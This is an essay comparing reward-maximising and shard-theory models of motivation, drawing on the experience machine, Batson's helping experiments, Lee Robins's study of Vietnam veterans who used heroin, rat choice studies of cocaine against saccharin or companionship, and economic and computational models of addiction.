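Suppose that the machine would give a woman 10 units of reward a day, while her ordinary life gives her 3. Her value function has learned from being lied to, from losing touch with friends and from hospital beds with wires, so it scores a day in the machine at 1. She refuses, and sincerely says that she would hate it. If she spent a few days inside and remembered them afterwards, prediction errors would correct the estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would reach 1.9 after the first day, 2.7 after the second and 3.4 after the third. Her estimate would then exceed the 3 she gets from ordinary life, and she would want to go back. A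 shard theorist expects the same change, so letting people try the machine wouldn't show which model is right.

The philosopher Matthew Silverstein's 2000 defence of hedonism raises the same difficulty. He argued that pleasure shapes all our desires, including our desire to avoid the machine. A shard theorist could accept nearly all of this as an account of where desires come from, though not of what they are for. A weaker version of the argument is harder to dismiss. People may refuse to plug in because the thought of it is unpleasant now, much as some people avoid the dentist although they know they would be better off going. This is close to Byrnes's view that the brain evaluates the thought a person is having. De Font-Reaulx's agent would also refuse the machine, for the same reason it refuses the electrode.

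### Helping without hearing the result

Social psychologists have separated the feeling from the thing in real choices, though with much smaller stakes. People who feel empathy for someone in trouble are more likely to help. C. Daniel Batson has long argued that they help because they want the other person to be better off, a view he calls the empathy-altruism hypothesis. His opponents suspect that they help to get some feeling for themselves.

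People might help others to relieve their own distress at watching them suffer. In Batson's best-known experiments, students watched a young woman called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Some were free to leave after a short time, while others would have to keep watching. Someone who only wanted to stop feeling upset should leave when leaving was easy. Students who felt little empathy mostly did, but those who felt a lot tended to take Elaine's place anyway.

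Kyle Smith, Jack Keating and Ezra Stotland suggested in *Altruism Reconsidered* (1989) that a different feeling may motivate empathic people to help: the joy they expect to share when the other person's situation improves. If they walked away from Elaine, they would avoid distress but miss that joy, so Batson's earlier result can't rule this out. To test this, the researchers showed students an interview with a struggling fellow student and gave them the chance to help her. They told some students that they would later find out how she was doing and others that they wouldn't. They concluded that empathic people were especially helpful because of the prospect of hearing good news.

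Suppose that helping takes a student 2 units of effort, that hearing of the woman's recovery would bring him 5 units of joy, and that she has an 80 per cent chance of recovering. If he will hear the result, his expected joy is 4, so he gains 2 by helping. If he will never hear it, his expected joy is 0, so he loses 2. A student who helps only for this joy should therefore help only if he will hear the result, while one who wants the woman to recover has the same reason to help either way.

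Batson and colleagues (1991) replied with three experiments in *Empathic Joy and the Empathy-Altruism Hypothesis*. The first used much the same design, and empathic people didn't help more when they expected to learn the result. In the other two, participants couldn't help the person in need. They were told how likely it was that her situation had improved, then chose whether to hear an update on her. People who want to share in her joy should be keener to hear when good news is likely and prefer something else when it isn't. Among empathic participants, interest didn't rise with the odds in this way.

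This is the most direct evidence in this part of the dispute, because participants made a choice about someone they believed to be real, and the experimenters removed one pleasure while leaving the help unchanged. But it tests only that pleasure, so a defender of signal-seeking can still argue that participants helped for another feeling, such as pride, relief from guilt, or the pleasure of imagining that the woman is better. Batson designed further experiments to rule out several of these, but he could only test one at a time.

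The most persistent alternative came from Robert Cialdini and his colleagues, who argued in 1987 that empathy for a suffering person makes people sad, and that they help in order to cheer themselves up. In one experiment they gave participants a harmless substance and said it would fix their mood for a while, so that nothing they did could improve it. Empathic participants who believed this helped less. In 1989, Batson's group instead told some participants that they were about to see a film that would lift their mood, so they didn't need to help in order to feel better. Empathic participants helped just as much whether or not they expected the film. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, but the first supports Cialdini's account and the second counts against it. Talk of a mood-fixing drug may simply have drawn people's attention away from the person in need.

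In 1997 Cialdini and colleagues suggested instead that people help those they see as partly the same as themselves. They asked students how far they would go to help a near-stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a relative, and found that a sense of "oneness" with the person predicted the answers better than empathy did. If this is right, helping may not be altruistic in Batson's sense, since it isn't clear that the helper is acting for someone else. But it doesn't support signal-seeking either, because a man who pays his brother's rent because he regards his brother's troubles as his own still wants the rent paid, and a drug that made him believe it was paid wouldn't give him that.

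The planning version is consistent with everything that Batson found. A student's value function may have learned from hundreds of earlier occasions that it is good when people in trouble recover, so it gives a high score to a plan in which this woman recovers, whether or not the student will hear about it. On Byrnes's account, the thought of her recovery could also trigger a reward signal at the moment of choice, which the experimenter's later silence could not undo. The shard picture explains the same behaviour by a concern for other people that past rewards have built. The two accounts would predict different behaviour only if someone went on helping for months without ever seeing or imagining any good result, because the value function's estimate should then fall while the concern might last. Batson's experiments did not test this, since participants had only one chance to help.

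## American soldiers and heroin in Vietnam

If a drug habit depends on the surroundings where it formed, it should weaken when the user moves somewhere new. The American withdrawal from Vietnam came close to testing this. In 1971, thousands of soldiers who had become addicted to heroin in Vietnam returned to the United States, where hardly any of them had used it before.

### How Lee Robins followed the soldiers

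In 1971, two congressmen came back from Vietnam claiming that 10–15 per cent of servicemen were addicted to heroin. The United States was withdrawing 200,000 troops, and many people feared that addicted veterans would overwhelm treatment clinics and turn to crime to pay for the drug. President Nixon put Jerome Jaffe in charge of a new drug office. Jaffe had the military test all servicemen's urine for opiates before they went home (Hall and Weier, 2016, *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans*). Those who tested positive had to go through detoxification, which delayed their return by up to two weeks, but they faced no other punishment.

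Jaffe also commissioned the sociologist Lee Robins to find out what happened to the men afterwards. According to *How permanent was Vietnam drug addiction?* (Robins, Davis and Nurco, 1974), the study was meant to help officials plan services for the soldiers and to show how drug use develops when young men from all social backgrounds can easily get drugs.

Robins chose Army enlisted men because they spent their whole tour in Vietnam. From the about 14,000 who returned in September 1971, her team drew one sample at random and another from the men who had tested positive. The team used the random sample to estimate rates for the whole group, and the other to get enough drug users to study closely. They interviewed about 900 men 8–12 months after their return, roughly 95 per cent of those selected, and collected urine samples from nearly all of them.

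Veterans had reason to lie about illegal drugs. In *Vietnam: Follow-Up Study*, Robins explains that her team identified each interview only by a number and replaced it with a second number abroad, so nobody in either country could match interviews to names. Of the men whose military records showed drug use, 97 per cent admitted it to the interviewer. In 1974, three years after their return, the team interviewed 617 of the men again, along with 284 similar men who had never served.

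### What the veterans reported

In the random sample, 43 per cent had used an opiate in Vietnam and 34 per cent had used heroin. About 20 per cent had been addicted, with heavy use and withdrawal symptoms lasting at least two days. Heroin was so pure and cheap that most users smoked it in cigarettes, and only 9 per cent injected it. Bet On It's *What the Infamous Heroin Study Said*, a blog post that quotes the three-year follow-up, reports that 54 per cent of those who tried heroin in Vietnam became addicted, as did 73 per cent of those who used it at least five times.

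In their first year home, 10 per cent of the sample used heroin, and just under 1 per cent became addicted again. In the second and third years, 2 per cent reported addiction.

These percentages are easy to mix up, because some refer to all the soldiers and others only to those who had been addicted. Of every 100 soldiers, about 20 were addicted in Vietnam. One of those 20 was addicted again within a year, which is the 5 per cent relapse rate that Satel and Lilienfeld (2014), in *Addiction and the Brain-Disease Fallacy*, report. Over three years, 12 per cent of the 20 relapsed into addiction, or two or three men. (In her encyclopedia entry Robins gives 12 per cent for the first year alone, which looks like a slip, since it would mean more than twice as many men as she found.)

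Many people initially disbelieved the findings, and some suspected a cover-up, but an investigative journalist found no evidence of fraud. Robins and her co-authors concluded in 1975 that people addicted to narcotics can, at least sometimes, avoid them in other social circumstances. She also held that every survey of drug use reflects the prices, purity and attitudes of its time. But according to Hall and Weier, she complained in 1993 that others too often dismissed her results as a fluke of one unusual war.

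### Old cues or higher costs

Coming home changed almost all of the soldiers' circumstances at once. They had mostly used heroin behind the lines or on leave, to get high and to cope with boredom, homesickness and bad sleep. A shard built in those situations should seldom become active in an American suburb, so the men should have felt little pull towards heroin there. Robins asked former addicts who had used no narcotics for two years whether they ever felt like taking them. A quarter said they did, and only 4 per cent reported a real craving. This fits the shard model, but the men with the strongest cravings may have gone back to heroin, which would have excluded them from this group.

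Heroin was also much worse value at home. In Vietnam it was about 90 per cent pure, and a day's supply cost $6. In the United States, a single street bag cost $20 and was about 10 per cent pure, so users had to inject it to get the most for their money. Most veterans said they could easily get heroin where they lived. When Robins asked why they hadn't used it, they mainly said they feared addiction, damage to their health, arrest, and the disapproval of friends and family.

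A reward maximiser would refuse heroin for those reasons, but a shard theorist could accept them too, because a man who cares about his family has a reason not to upset them. Nobody mentioned missing cues, but this is weak evidence, since people may not notice when something that used to tempt them is gone.

To separate the two explanations, we would need the costs to change while the surroundings stayed the same, or the reverse. The urine tests did the first. Satel and Lilienfeld report that most soldiers stopped using narcotics as word of the tests spread. They were still in Vietnam, with the same friends and the same cheap heroin, and all they had to gain was an earlier flight home. (Almost all the men who failed passed on their second try, but this shows less, because the army had put them through detoxification in between.)

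The soldiers' response to drug testing is probably the most useful detail in the episode, because it shows that a modest incentive could interrupt the habit while they were still in Vietnam. However, the tests detected only recent use, so a soldier could pass by stopping briefly. A shard theorist can also fairly reply that the thought of going home outweighed the pull of heroin, but must then give up the claim that the men stopped because they had lost the cues that prompted their heroin use.

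Heroin use fell after veterans returned home, but Hall and Weier report that they went on using cannabis, amphetamines and barbiturates at similar rates. Cannabis smokers had left the same surroundings as heroin smokers, but cannabis was easy to get at home and people disapproved of it much less. If leaving Vietnam had been enough to break a drug habit, cannabis use should have fallen too. It may have persisted because many of the men already associated cannabis with home, where most young adults had tried it by the mid-1970s. We could test this by checking whether men who first smoked it in Vietnam were more likely to stop.

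The men also drank more when alcohol was easier to get. About one in four had been heavy drinkers with alcohol-related symptoms before the war. In Vietnam, where the Army allowed enlisted men only beer and many were under 21, this fell to one in six. After their return, heavy drinking rose again, especially among men who had used heroin. Someone who wants to be intoxicated and takes whatever is easiest to get would behave like this. An attachment specific to heroin wouldn't lead a man to drink heavily, although familiar surroundings could revive an old attachment to drinking.

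### Using heroin again without becoming addicted

About 20 in every 100 soldiers had been addicted to heroin in Vietnam. At home, about ten of those 20 used it again at least once, about five used it regularly for a time, and two or three became addicted again. *Post-Vietnam heroin use and injection by returning US veterans* (2003), a later analysis of 374 men who had used heroin in Vietnam, likewise found that most used it very occasionally or not at all after their return.

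This counts heavily against the idea that one dose is enough to bring an addiction back. Its implications for the two models are less clear. In Becker and Murphy's economic model, past use strengthens the desire for more, but this effect fades. If a tenth of it fades each day, as in the cigarette example, only about 4 per cent is left after a month without the drug. A returning soldier would be much like a newcomer to heroin, and at American prices he would have little reason to start again.

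In their model, people also tend to use strongly addictive goods either heavily or not at all. The veterans fit this pattern less well. Of those who had used heroin in the previous two years, only a quarter had ever used it daily in that time, and fewer than half had used it more than once a week for a month or more. The occasional users might have been quitting, or American heroin may have been too weak to create much appetite for it.

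Shard theory can explain why the first dose at home didn't revive the old habit, because the men took it in a new setting. It has more trouble with the later doses, which should have started to build a new habit tied to home. In the example of the baby and the reward button, a single press was enough to start one. Shard theorists would need to explain why heroin worked so much more slowly on these men, perhaps because the heroin was weak and their other values now opposed it.

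The men who did go back to narcotics were mostly those who had used drugs before they joined the Army. We would expect this if they were returning to streets and friends they already associated with drugs. But these men also tended to come from big cities, have less education and have family histories of drug use and crime. They probably knew where to buy heroin and had less to lose by using it, so we would also expect these relapses if the men were maximising reward. The 2003 analysis doesn't separate these explanations. It found that men were more likely to inject after the war if they had spent time with drug users before their service, or if they lived on the east or west coast.

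Robins's more informative comparison was with men who had qualified for the draft but never served. In the second and third years after the war, addiction was not significantly more common among drafted veterans than among these men. So a year surrounded by cheap heroin had little lasting effect on the group as a whole. The shard model allows for this, but it also predicts that the craving should return if veterans encounter the old cues again. No one tested that prediction by sending them back to Vietnam.

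### Drug users who never went to Vietnam

In *Natural Recovery from Heroin Addiction*, Waldorf and Biernacki warn that findings about soldiers who smoked heroin in a war zone may apply poorly to Americans who inject it at home. But they also describe an earlier survey by Robins of 235 black men who had gone to school in St. Louis. Twenty-two had been addicted to heroin, and only four had used it in the previous year. Unlike the soldiers, these men had not all moved from one country to another, so a shared move can't explain why the other 18 had stopped.

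The best population figures for other drugs come from a survey of 43,093 American adults in 2001–2002. *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence on nicotine* (Lopez-Quintero, Pérez de los Cobos and colleagues, 2010) uses it to estimate how many users ever become dependent, and Drug Policy Facts reproduces the results. *Addiction and Choice* (Heyman, 2013) uses the same survey to show how long dependence lasts. The last column is calculated from Heyman's half-lives and assumes, as he does, that the same share of the remaining users stops each year.

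| Drug | Users dependent within ten years of first use | Users ever dependent | Time until half had stopped | Share stopping each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | 14.8% | 20.9% | 4 years | about 16% |
| Cannabis | 5.9% | 8.9% | 6 years | about 11% |
| Alcohol | 11.0% | 22.7% | 16 years | about 4% |

The table leaves out heroin, so we can't compare its figures directly with those from the Vietnam study. But 54 per cent of heroin users in Vietnam became addicted, far more than the share of cocaine users who ever become dependent, though less than the 67.5 per cent of nicotine users who do. The veterans' recovery therefore doesn't mean that their addictions were rare or trivial.

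Most people in the survey recovered without a change as drastic as leaving a war. Former addicts often say that they quit to be better parents, to make their own parents proud or to stop embarrassing their families. Heyman also finds that people stay addicted longer if they are single, poorer or less educated. He takes this as evidence that addicts choose rather than being compelled. It doesn't show how they choose, because a family's respect could be a reward that addicts expect or something they value in itself.

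Both models may be able to explain the steady rate of quitting, though it looks like a problem for them. If each use strengthens the habit, people dependent for ten years should find it harder to stop than people dependent for two. But a habit can stop getting stronger, as the baby's did once he was almost certain to press the button. Also, those who find it easiest to quit leave the group first, which should lower the rate over time. If the rate stays level, the remaining users may be gaining new reasons to stop, such as jobs and children, which could hide the effect of a habit that is still getting stronger.

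Surveys like this miss users who have died or whom interviewers can't find. Heyman thinks there are too few of them to change the results much. Other national surveys find similar rates of recovery. In Canada, *Is Recovery from Cannabis Dependence Possible?* found that 72 per cent of people who had ever been dependent on cannabis were in remission in the past year. However, *Remission from Alcohol Use Disorder among Males in the Lundby Cohort*, which followed Swedish men from 1947 to 1997, found that only 64 of 312 men with an alcohol disorder recovered, and 160 died during the study. For alcohol at least, asking survivors about their past may make recovery look more common than it is.

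### Why clinics see more relapse

Doctors who treat addicts see much higher relapse rates than Robins found. In earlier American follow-up studies, more than 90 per cent of treated heroin addicts relapsed within a year. The US National Institute on Drug Abuse puts relapse among treated drug users at 40–60 per cent.

Satel and Lilienfeld attribute the contrast to the "clinician's illusion", the mistake of judging all addicts by those who keep coming back for treatment. In the survey Heyman used, only 16 per cent of currently dependent people were in treatment. Waldorf and Biernacki describe a study of young American men in which 65 per cent of those treated for heroin use were still using it, compared with 27 per cent of those never treated. Some of the untreated men had probably never been addicted, so the real gap may be smaller.

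The few veterans who became addicted again and sought treatment relapsed as often as other treated heroin addicts, even though their addiction, like that of the veterans who recovered, had begun in Vietnam. This suggests that relapse is so common among clinic patients mainly because of which addicts end up in treatment. Points, a website on the history of drugs, attributes much of the veterans' recovery to treatment on demand. But Waldorf and Biernacki report that untreated veterans did about as well as treated ones.

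Even among treated heroin users, many eventually stop. Marel, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health*, followed an Australian group for 18–20 years. The share who had used heroin in the past month fell from 98.7 per cent to 24.4 per cent. *Factors affecting repeated cessations of injecting drug use and relapses*, a study of people in Edinburgh who injected drugs, found that they often stopped and started again, but that after two years without injecting, their risk of relapse was a tenth of what it had been at first. This may be because the pull of the drug fades with time, as both models allow, or because the people most likely to relapse had already done so.

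## Choosing between a drug and something else

When the soldiers flew home from Vietnam, their surroundings and the price of heroin changed at the same time. In a laboratory, experimenters can keep the surroundings fixed and change only the alternatives to the drug. If drug users maximise reward, they should turn the drug down when they can have something better instead.

### Cocaine or sweetened water

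In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) put rats in a chamber with two levers. One sent 0.25 mg of cocaine into a vein, and the other gave the rat 20 seconds at a spout of water sweetened with saccharin. Each day the rats had two chances to try each lever alone, then chose between them eight times, ten minutes apart. None had taken cocaine or tasted a sweetener before the experiment.

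On the first day, the 43 rats that could earn both rewards had no preference. By the second day they favoured saccharin, and once their choices had settled they chose cocaine about 16 per cent of the time. Including the doses from the trial presses, they took about three doses of cocaine a day, while rats with nothing else to choose take about 30 in the same time.

Lenoir and colleagues then tried to shift the rats' preference towards cocaine. They raised the dose sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions, and delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds. They also required eight presses for either reward instead of two. The rats still preferred saccharin, and their preference was stronger when eight presses were required. Eleven other rats first had access to cocaine for six hours a day over 18 days, during which their daily intake more than tripled. When later offered saccharin as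 well, none of them preferred cocaine.

The rats' preference had limits. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, a follow-up, measured the preference by increasing the effort required for sweet water to as much as 16 times that for cocaine, to find the point at which rats chose each equally often. *Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations*, a review of similar experiments, concludes that most rats strongly prefer sugar to cocaine but that changes in dose, effort or delay can offset this. A reward maximiser would make such trade-offs.

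It is less clear what the rats were maximising. Lenoir and colleagues pooled measurements from 18 earlier papers and found that cocaine raises dopamine in the ventral striatum, a region central to reward learning, far more than sweet water does. A rat maximising dopamine should therefore have chosen cocaine. The result is also awkward for shard theorists if they treat the amount of dopamine as the reward signal, because the bigger signal should have built the stronger attachment. Lenoir and colleagues suggest that the cells receiving the dopamine may respond less when cocaine floods them, or that sweetness acts through the brain's opioids. Cocaine also activates stress pathways, and inexperienced rats waited an average of 49 seconds before trying the cocaine lever, compared with 6 seconds for saccharin. But stress probably isn't the whole explanation, since the heavy users hesitated much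 less and still preferred saccharin.

The heavy users' preference for saccharin could still fit shard theory, even though cocaine had rewarded them hundreds of times before they first tasted saccharin. The daily trials with a single lever kept giving them the chance to discover saccharin, and its rewards could then have built a stronger tendency than cocaine had. To test whether an old attachment keeps rats away from rewards that could weaken it, experimenters would have to let them avoid the alternative altogether.

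Monkeys behave differently from the rats. *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration* describes rhesus monkeys that could eat only by choosing food over cocaine. Over eight days they chose cocaine almost every time and lost 6–10 per cent of their body weight. This is a problem for Keramati and Gutkin's theory, under which food should have become more rewarding as the monkeys got hungrier. Most of the monkey experiments offered plain food, which may explain part of the contrast with the rats. But when one experiment offered a one-gram sugar pellet, every monkey preferred the highest dose of cocaine. Lenoir and colleagues acknowledge that primates may be more susceptible to cocaine, in which case the rats are a poor guide to people.

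### A drug or a companion

Shard theorists usually mention friends and family when they explain why people refuse drugs, so a choice between a drug and company is closer to their argument. Marco Venniro and colleagues gave rats this choice in *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018). One lever delivered heroin or methamphetamine, and the other opened a door to another rat. According to NIDA's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), the rats chose the other rat more than 90 per cent of the time, even after many days of taking methamphetamine. They chose it less often when it came after a delay or with a punishment. Rats with higher addiction scores were no more affected by the delay or the punishment than the others.

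The researchers also compared rats that went without methamphetamine because the experimenters withheld it with rats that could have had it but kept choosing company. They measured craving by counting how often the rats pressed for the drug in a 30-minute session. Between day 1 and day 15 of abstinence, presses by the rats denied the drug rose from about 25 to about 38 in females and from about 15 to about 35 in males. Among the rats that chose company, both sexes pressed about 20 times on each of those days, and the slight increase by day 45 was not statistically significant.

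Neither model predicts that craving will grow during abstinence. In Becker and Murphy's model, the effect of past use starts to fade as soon as use stops. A learned estimate of the drug's reward shouldn't change without new experience, and neither should a shard. So something else must happen in the brain during forced abstinence. A shard theorist, at least, can explain the second group more easily, because these rats kept earning company in the presence of the drug lever and so could build a competing tendency there. If people are similar, how someone stops matters as well as how long ago they stopped. Venniro cautions, though, that human social life is vastly more complicated than that of rats.

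The rats may have valued the reward signal that companions produce, and not the companions themselves. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* reports that certain neurons in rats became active during contact with younger rats, and that rats would also work to have those neurons activated artificially. As with the electrodes, this does not show what the rats want when they open the door.

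### Money or vouchers

Hart (2000), in *Alternative reinforcers differentially modify cocaine self-administration by humans*, studied six experienced cocaine smokers who stayed in hospital for the experiment. In some sessions they could choose between smoked cocaine and $5 in cash, and in others between smoked cocaine and a $5 merchandise voucher. Both alternatives reduced how much cocaine they smoked, though not equally. In *Alternative reinforcer response cost impacts cocaine choice in humans* (2012), people who snorted cocaine chose it less often when the alternative took less work to earn than the drug.

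These users could turn down the drug even when the experimenters offered it to them. But their situation was unusual, because the six were in a hospital and knew they would soon be free to use again. They could take the $5 that day and buy cocaine the next week. Laboratory alternatives also seem to work less well once a user has had several doses and is bingeing.

Contingency management rewards patients for meeting a goal, such as a drug-free urine sample. It is a better test because patients take part while living their ordinary lives. *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder* pooled trials in patients taking medication for opioid addiction. In 18 of 22 studies, rewards significantly increased abstinence from stimulants such as cocaine. The average effect was 0.70 standard deviations, so about 76 per cent of rewarded patients did better than the average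 patient in the comparison group. The effect on abstinence from illicit opioids was 0.58 standard deviations.

It is odd that such small rewards work on people who already risk their jobs, health and families. A maximiser who discounts steeply could behave like this. With a daily discount factor of 0.9, a $1,000 loss 60 days away counts for less than $2 today, so a $5 voucher available now matters more. In the shard model, the voucher is part of the situation in which the patient decides, whereas his daughter may not come to mind when a dealer calls.

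*Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* hypothesises, much like the second explanation, that a concrete alternative gets patients to deliberate between two options, when they might otherwise only have considered whether the drug was worth its price. The paper suggests that this may be why schemes that offer the chance of a prize can work with cheaper rewards than voucher schemes need. If so, the patients weren't simply adding up expected dollars. But people also enjoy lotteries for their own sake, and a maximiser could count that enjoyment as part of the reward.

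Patients' behaviour after the payments end should be more informative. *Impact of Continuing Care on Recovery From Substance Use Disorder* describes a trial in which some cocaine patients were paid for abstaining over 12 weeks. They did better over an 18-month follow-up than unpaid patients, and the paid patients who also had cognitive behavioural therapy did best. *Targeting Addiction Treatment Engagement* cites a meta-analysis that found a similar advantage a year after treatment.

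If patients abstained only for the money, they should have gone back to cocaine when the payments stopped, so something else had changed by then. Unfortunately, each model can explain the change. In Becker and Murphy's model, 12 weeks is long enough for most of the appetite built by past use to fade. In the planning version, patients may have learned that sober life is better than they expected. A shard theorist would say that patients grew more attached to whatever they did with their sober evenings over the 12 weeks.

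### Cigarette prices and milk

Outside the laboratory, economists can look for the distinctive prediction of the rational addiction model, that people will use less of an addictive good now if they expect it to cost more later. Most tests have used long records of prices and consumption. The standard test fits an equation like this one:

c(this year) = a + b₁ × c(last year) + b₂ × p(this year) + b₃ × c(next year)

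Here c is the amount people consume and p is the price. If b₁ is positive, past use appears to increase present use. If b₃ is positive, people appear to take their future use into account, since smoking now is more worthwhile for someone who will also smoke next year.

Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied this test to Canadian data and found that milk, eggs and oranges also looked rationally addictive, and that milk looked more addictive than cigarettes.

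The explanation is that most consumption changes slowly. Suppose nobody plans ahead, but milk drinking varies around a constant average, and 90 per cent of any departure from that average carries over to the next year, with the rest left to chance. If we predict each year's consumption from the years on either side, the best weight for each neighbour is 0.9 / (1 + 0.9²), or about 0.5. So b₁ and b₃ are both strongly positive, as they would be for a far-sighted addict. Economists use more elaborate statistical methods, but Auld and Grootendorst showed by simulation that these often produce the same false result when consumption is steady from year to year. They concluded that researchers often can't use such records to distinguish rational addiction from mere persistence.

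Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, revised the test by replacing next year's consumption with next year's price. In the same Canadian data, only cigarettes passed the revised test. The coefficient on next year's cigarette price was −0.140 (standard error 0.015), so Canadians smoked less in years before a price rise. Next year's price made no clear difference to consumption of eggs or oranges.

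This is better evidence for foresight than the old test provided, but it is still fragile. For milk, the coefficient on next year's price was 0.285, with a standard error of 0.169. This is twice the size of the cigarette coefficient and has the opposite sign, as if people drank more milk when they expected its price to rise. Dragone and Raggi would count a clear effect in either direction as foresight, so milk fails their test only because the estimate is imprecise. Oddly, smokers also seem to respond more to next year's price than to this year's, which had a coefficient of only −0.093. The data are annual national totals, and the test uses next year's actual price as a stand-in for what smokers expected.

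Even a perfect result would show only that smokers look ahead. Dragone and Raggi note that Gruber and Köszegi had earlier found that smokers who can't stick to their plans respond to announced taxes in much the same way as those who can, so it is hard to distinguish the two using price data. A smoker whose attachment to smoking conflicts with his attachment to his family could also look ahead and cut down before a tax rise. The price data are therefore evidence against smoking being pure habit, but they provide little evidence about whether smokers have one goal or many.

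### Wanting without liking

In 1993 Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed that repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine system lastingly oversensitive to drugs and the cues that go with them. Under this theory, called incentive-sensitisation, the change increases wanting (the pull towards the drug) but not liking (the pleasure it gives). An addict may crave a drug more and more while enjoying it the same amount or even less. Robinson and Berridge defended the theory again in a 2025 review, *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*.

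If they are right, addicts are not simply pursuing pleasure, because then they would pursue the drug less as they enjoyed it less. The planning version also has some difficulty, because an estimate of future reward should fall when the drug keeps disappointing. Its defenders could say that sensitisation distorts the estimate whenever a cue is present, but then people near cues are no longer maximising reward, even approximately. Shard theory fits more easily, since a sensitised cue has almost the effect that shard theorists attribute to a shard. But it doesn't predict the sensitisation, because reinforcement by other things, such as juice, isn't supposed to leave people craving what they have stopped enjoying.

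In the choice experiments, this sensitised wanting didn't make cocaine irresistible to the rats. By the fifth day, the same dose of cocaine made Lenoir's rats run about more than it had on the first, so they were sensitised in at least one respect, but they kept choosing saccharin. Ten other rats had an hour of access to cocaine just before making their choices, and they switched abruptly to saccharin when its lever appeared. Sensitisation may still explain why a cue makes a drug more tempting.

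There is also some doubt about how much cues matter in people. Hogarth (2020), in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, reports that people with more severe addictions do not reliably react more strongly to drug cues. We would expect them to if sensitisation to cues caused addiction. But people with severe addictions may meet cues far more often than people with mild ones, so they could have a worse problem with the same reaction to each cue.

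### Making mistakes when a cue appears

*Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, presents a model of how cues trigger drug use. In the model, a person is usually in a "cold" state, in which he weighs costs and benefits sensibly. A cue can put him into a "hot" state, in which he takes the drug even if he would otherwise prefer not to. Past use and going to places with many cues both make this more likely. He knows this and plans for it while he is cold.

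Suppose a party is worth 3 units to a recovering drinker and a relapse is worth −20. If something at the party has a 10 per cent chance of putting him into the hot state, he expects to gain 3 − 2 = 1 by going, so he goes. If years of drinking have raised the chance to 40 per cent, he expects to lose 5, so he stays at home. He might also pay to remove the temptation, for example by buying a drug that makes alcohol unpleasant. The drinker in the earlier example, who avoids the bar but goes in when he passes it, behaves in the same way.

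Bernheim and Rangel's model combines the two accounts, since the cold planner is a maximiser and the hot state works like an extreme shard, except that nothing can outweigh it. This is hard to reconcile with Hart's cocaine smokers, who were offered the drug and sometimes took the money instead. Bernheim and Rangel could answer that the smokers were in the cold state when they took the money, but then we need a way to identify the hot state that doesn't depend on whether someone takes the drug. A weaker version, in which cues strengthen the motivation to take the drug without determining the choice, is more plausible and much closer to shard theory.

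### A prediction error that never fades

David Redish located the problem in the learning signal itself. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), he pointed out that cocaine raises dopamine directly. In his model, it therefore keeps producing a prediction error even when the learner expects it. Leaving out the discount factor, and writing D for the drug's direct effect, the error after a cue is

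δ = the larger of [r + V(next) − V(cue) + D] and D

The error is therefore never smaller than D. With a learning rate of 0.1 and D at 1, the value of a cue for cocaine rises by at least 0.1 with every dose, so it reaches at least 10 after a hundred doses and 100 after a thousand. Eventually the drug should be chosen over any alternative.

The model predicts that a well-known effect called blocking should not occur with cocaine. If a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, and the experimenter then adds a light to the tone, the rat learns little about the light, because the food is no surprise. But if cocaine always produces a positive error, as in the model, the rat should learn about the light however well the tone already predicts the drug. Leigh Panlilio, Eric Thorndike and Charles Schindler tested this in 2007 and found that blocking does occur with cocaine, since rats that already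 knew one signal for the drug learned little about a second.

So rats seem able to learn to expect cocaine much as they expect food, at least well enough for learning to slow down. The heavy users in Lenoir's experiment also count against Redish's model. They must have taken several hundred doses, so according to the model they should have valued cocaine far more than something they had never tasted. Yet they came to prefer saccharin within ten days. The model might do better for some drugs or for especially vulnerable animals, but as a general explanation of addiction it predicts a stronger pull from cocaine than these experiments found.

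### Drugs as relief from distress

Hogarth thinks addicts mostly choose drugs for what they expect from them, and that misery makes them expect more. In one experiment, smokers chose between earning points for tobacco and points for food, then smoked until they had had enough. When they chose again, those whom the experimenters had put in a good mood chose tobacco less than before, as expected after smoking. Those whose mood had got worse chose it more. In a second experiment, gloomy statements made people choose alcohol over food more often, but only if they had said they drank to cope with bad feelings.

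Hogarth's main rivals say that addicts act from habit or compulsion, regardless of what the drug is now worth to them. He finds the evidence for habit weak, since most tests in people find that drug users still adjust their behaviour when an outcome loses its value. The main evidence for compulsion is that some animals keep taking a drug when each dose comes with an electric shock. Hogarth counts 15 studies that also used another measure of how much the animals valued the drug, such as how hard they would work for it without shocks. In 11 of them, the animals that put up with the shocks also valued the drug more, so they may have minded the shocks as much as the others did but wanted the drug more. He also describes a study of 127 student drinkers in which those with more symptoms of alcohol dependence chose alcohol more often, but adjusted their choices just as much as the others when the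 alternative got bigger or the alcohol came later.

Hogarth acknowledges gaps in the evidence. Many studies find that people with more severe alcohol dependence do not respond more strongly to a bad mood. The link is clearer for people who say they use drugs to cope. *Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards* counts 12 studies out of 14 in which such people chose drugs more often, and 8 out of 10 in which a bad mood affected their choices more. Most of the studies connecting trauma, coping and addiction collected data at a single point in time, so they can't establish what caused what. *Does compulsion explain addiction?* objects to the way Hogarth sets up the question, because the brain areas behind habitual and deliberate choice overlap considerably. Evidence that a person is weighing outcomes therefore doesn't exclude a contribution from habit.

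If Hogarth is right, the smokers' choices followed what a cigarette would do for them in their present state, which favours the planning version. But a bad mood is also a context in which many smokers have often reached for a cigarette and felt better. On the shard picture, the mood activates a tendency that earlier relief has built. This would also explain why the effect is strongest in people who use drugs to cope, since they have had the most practice.

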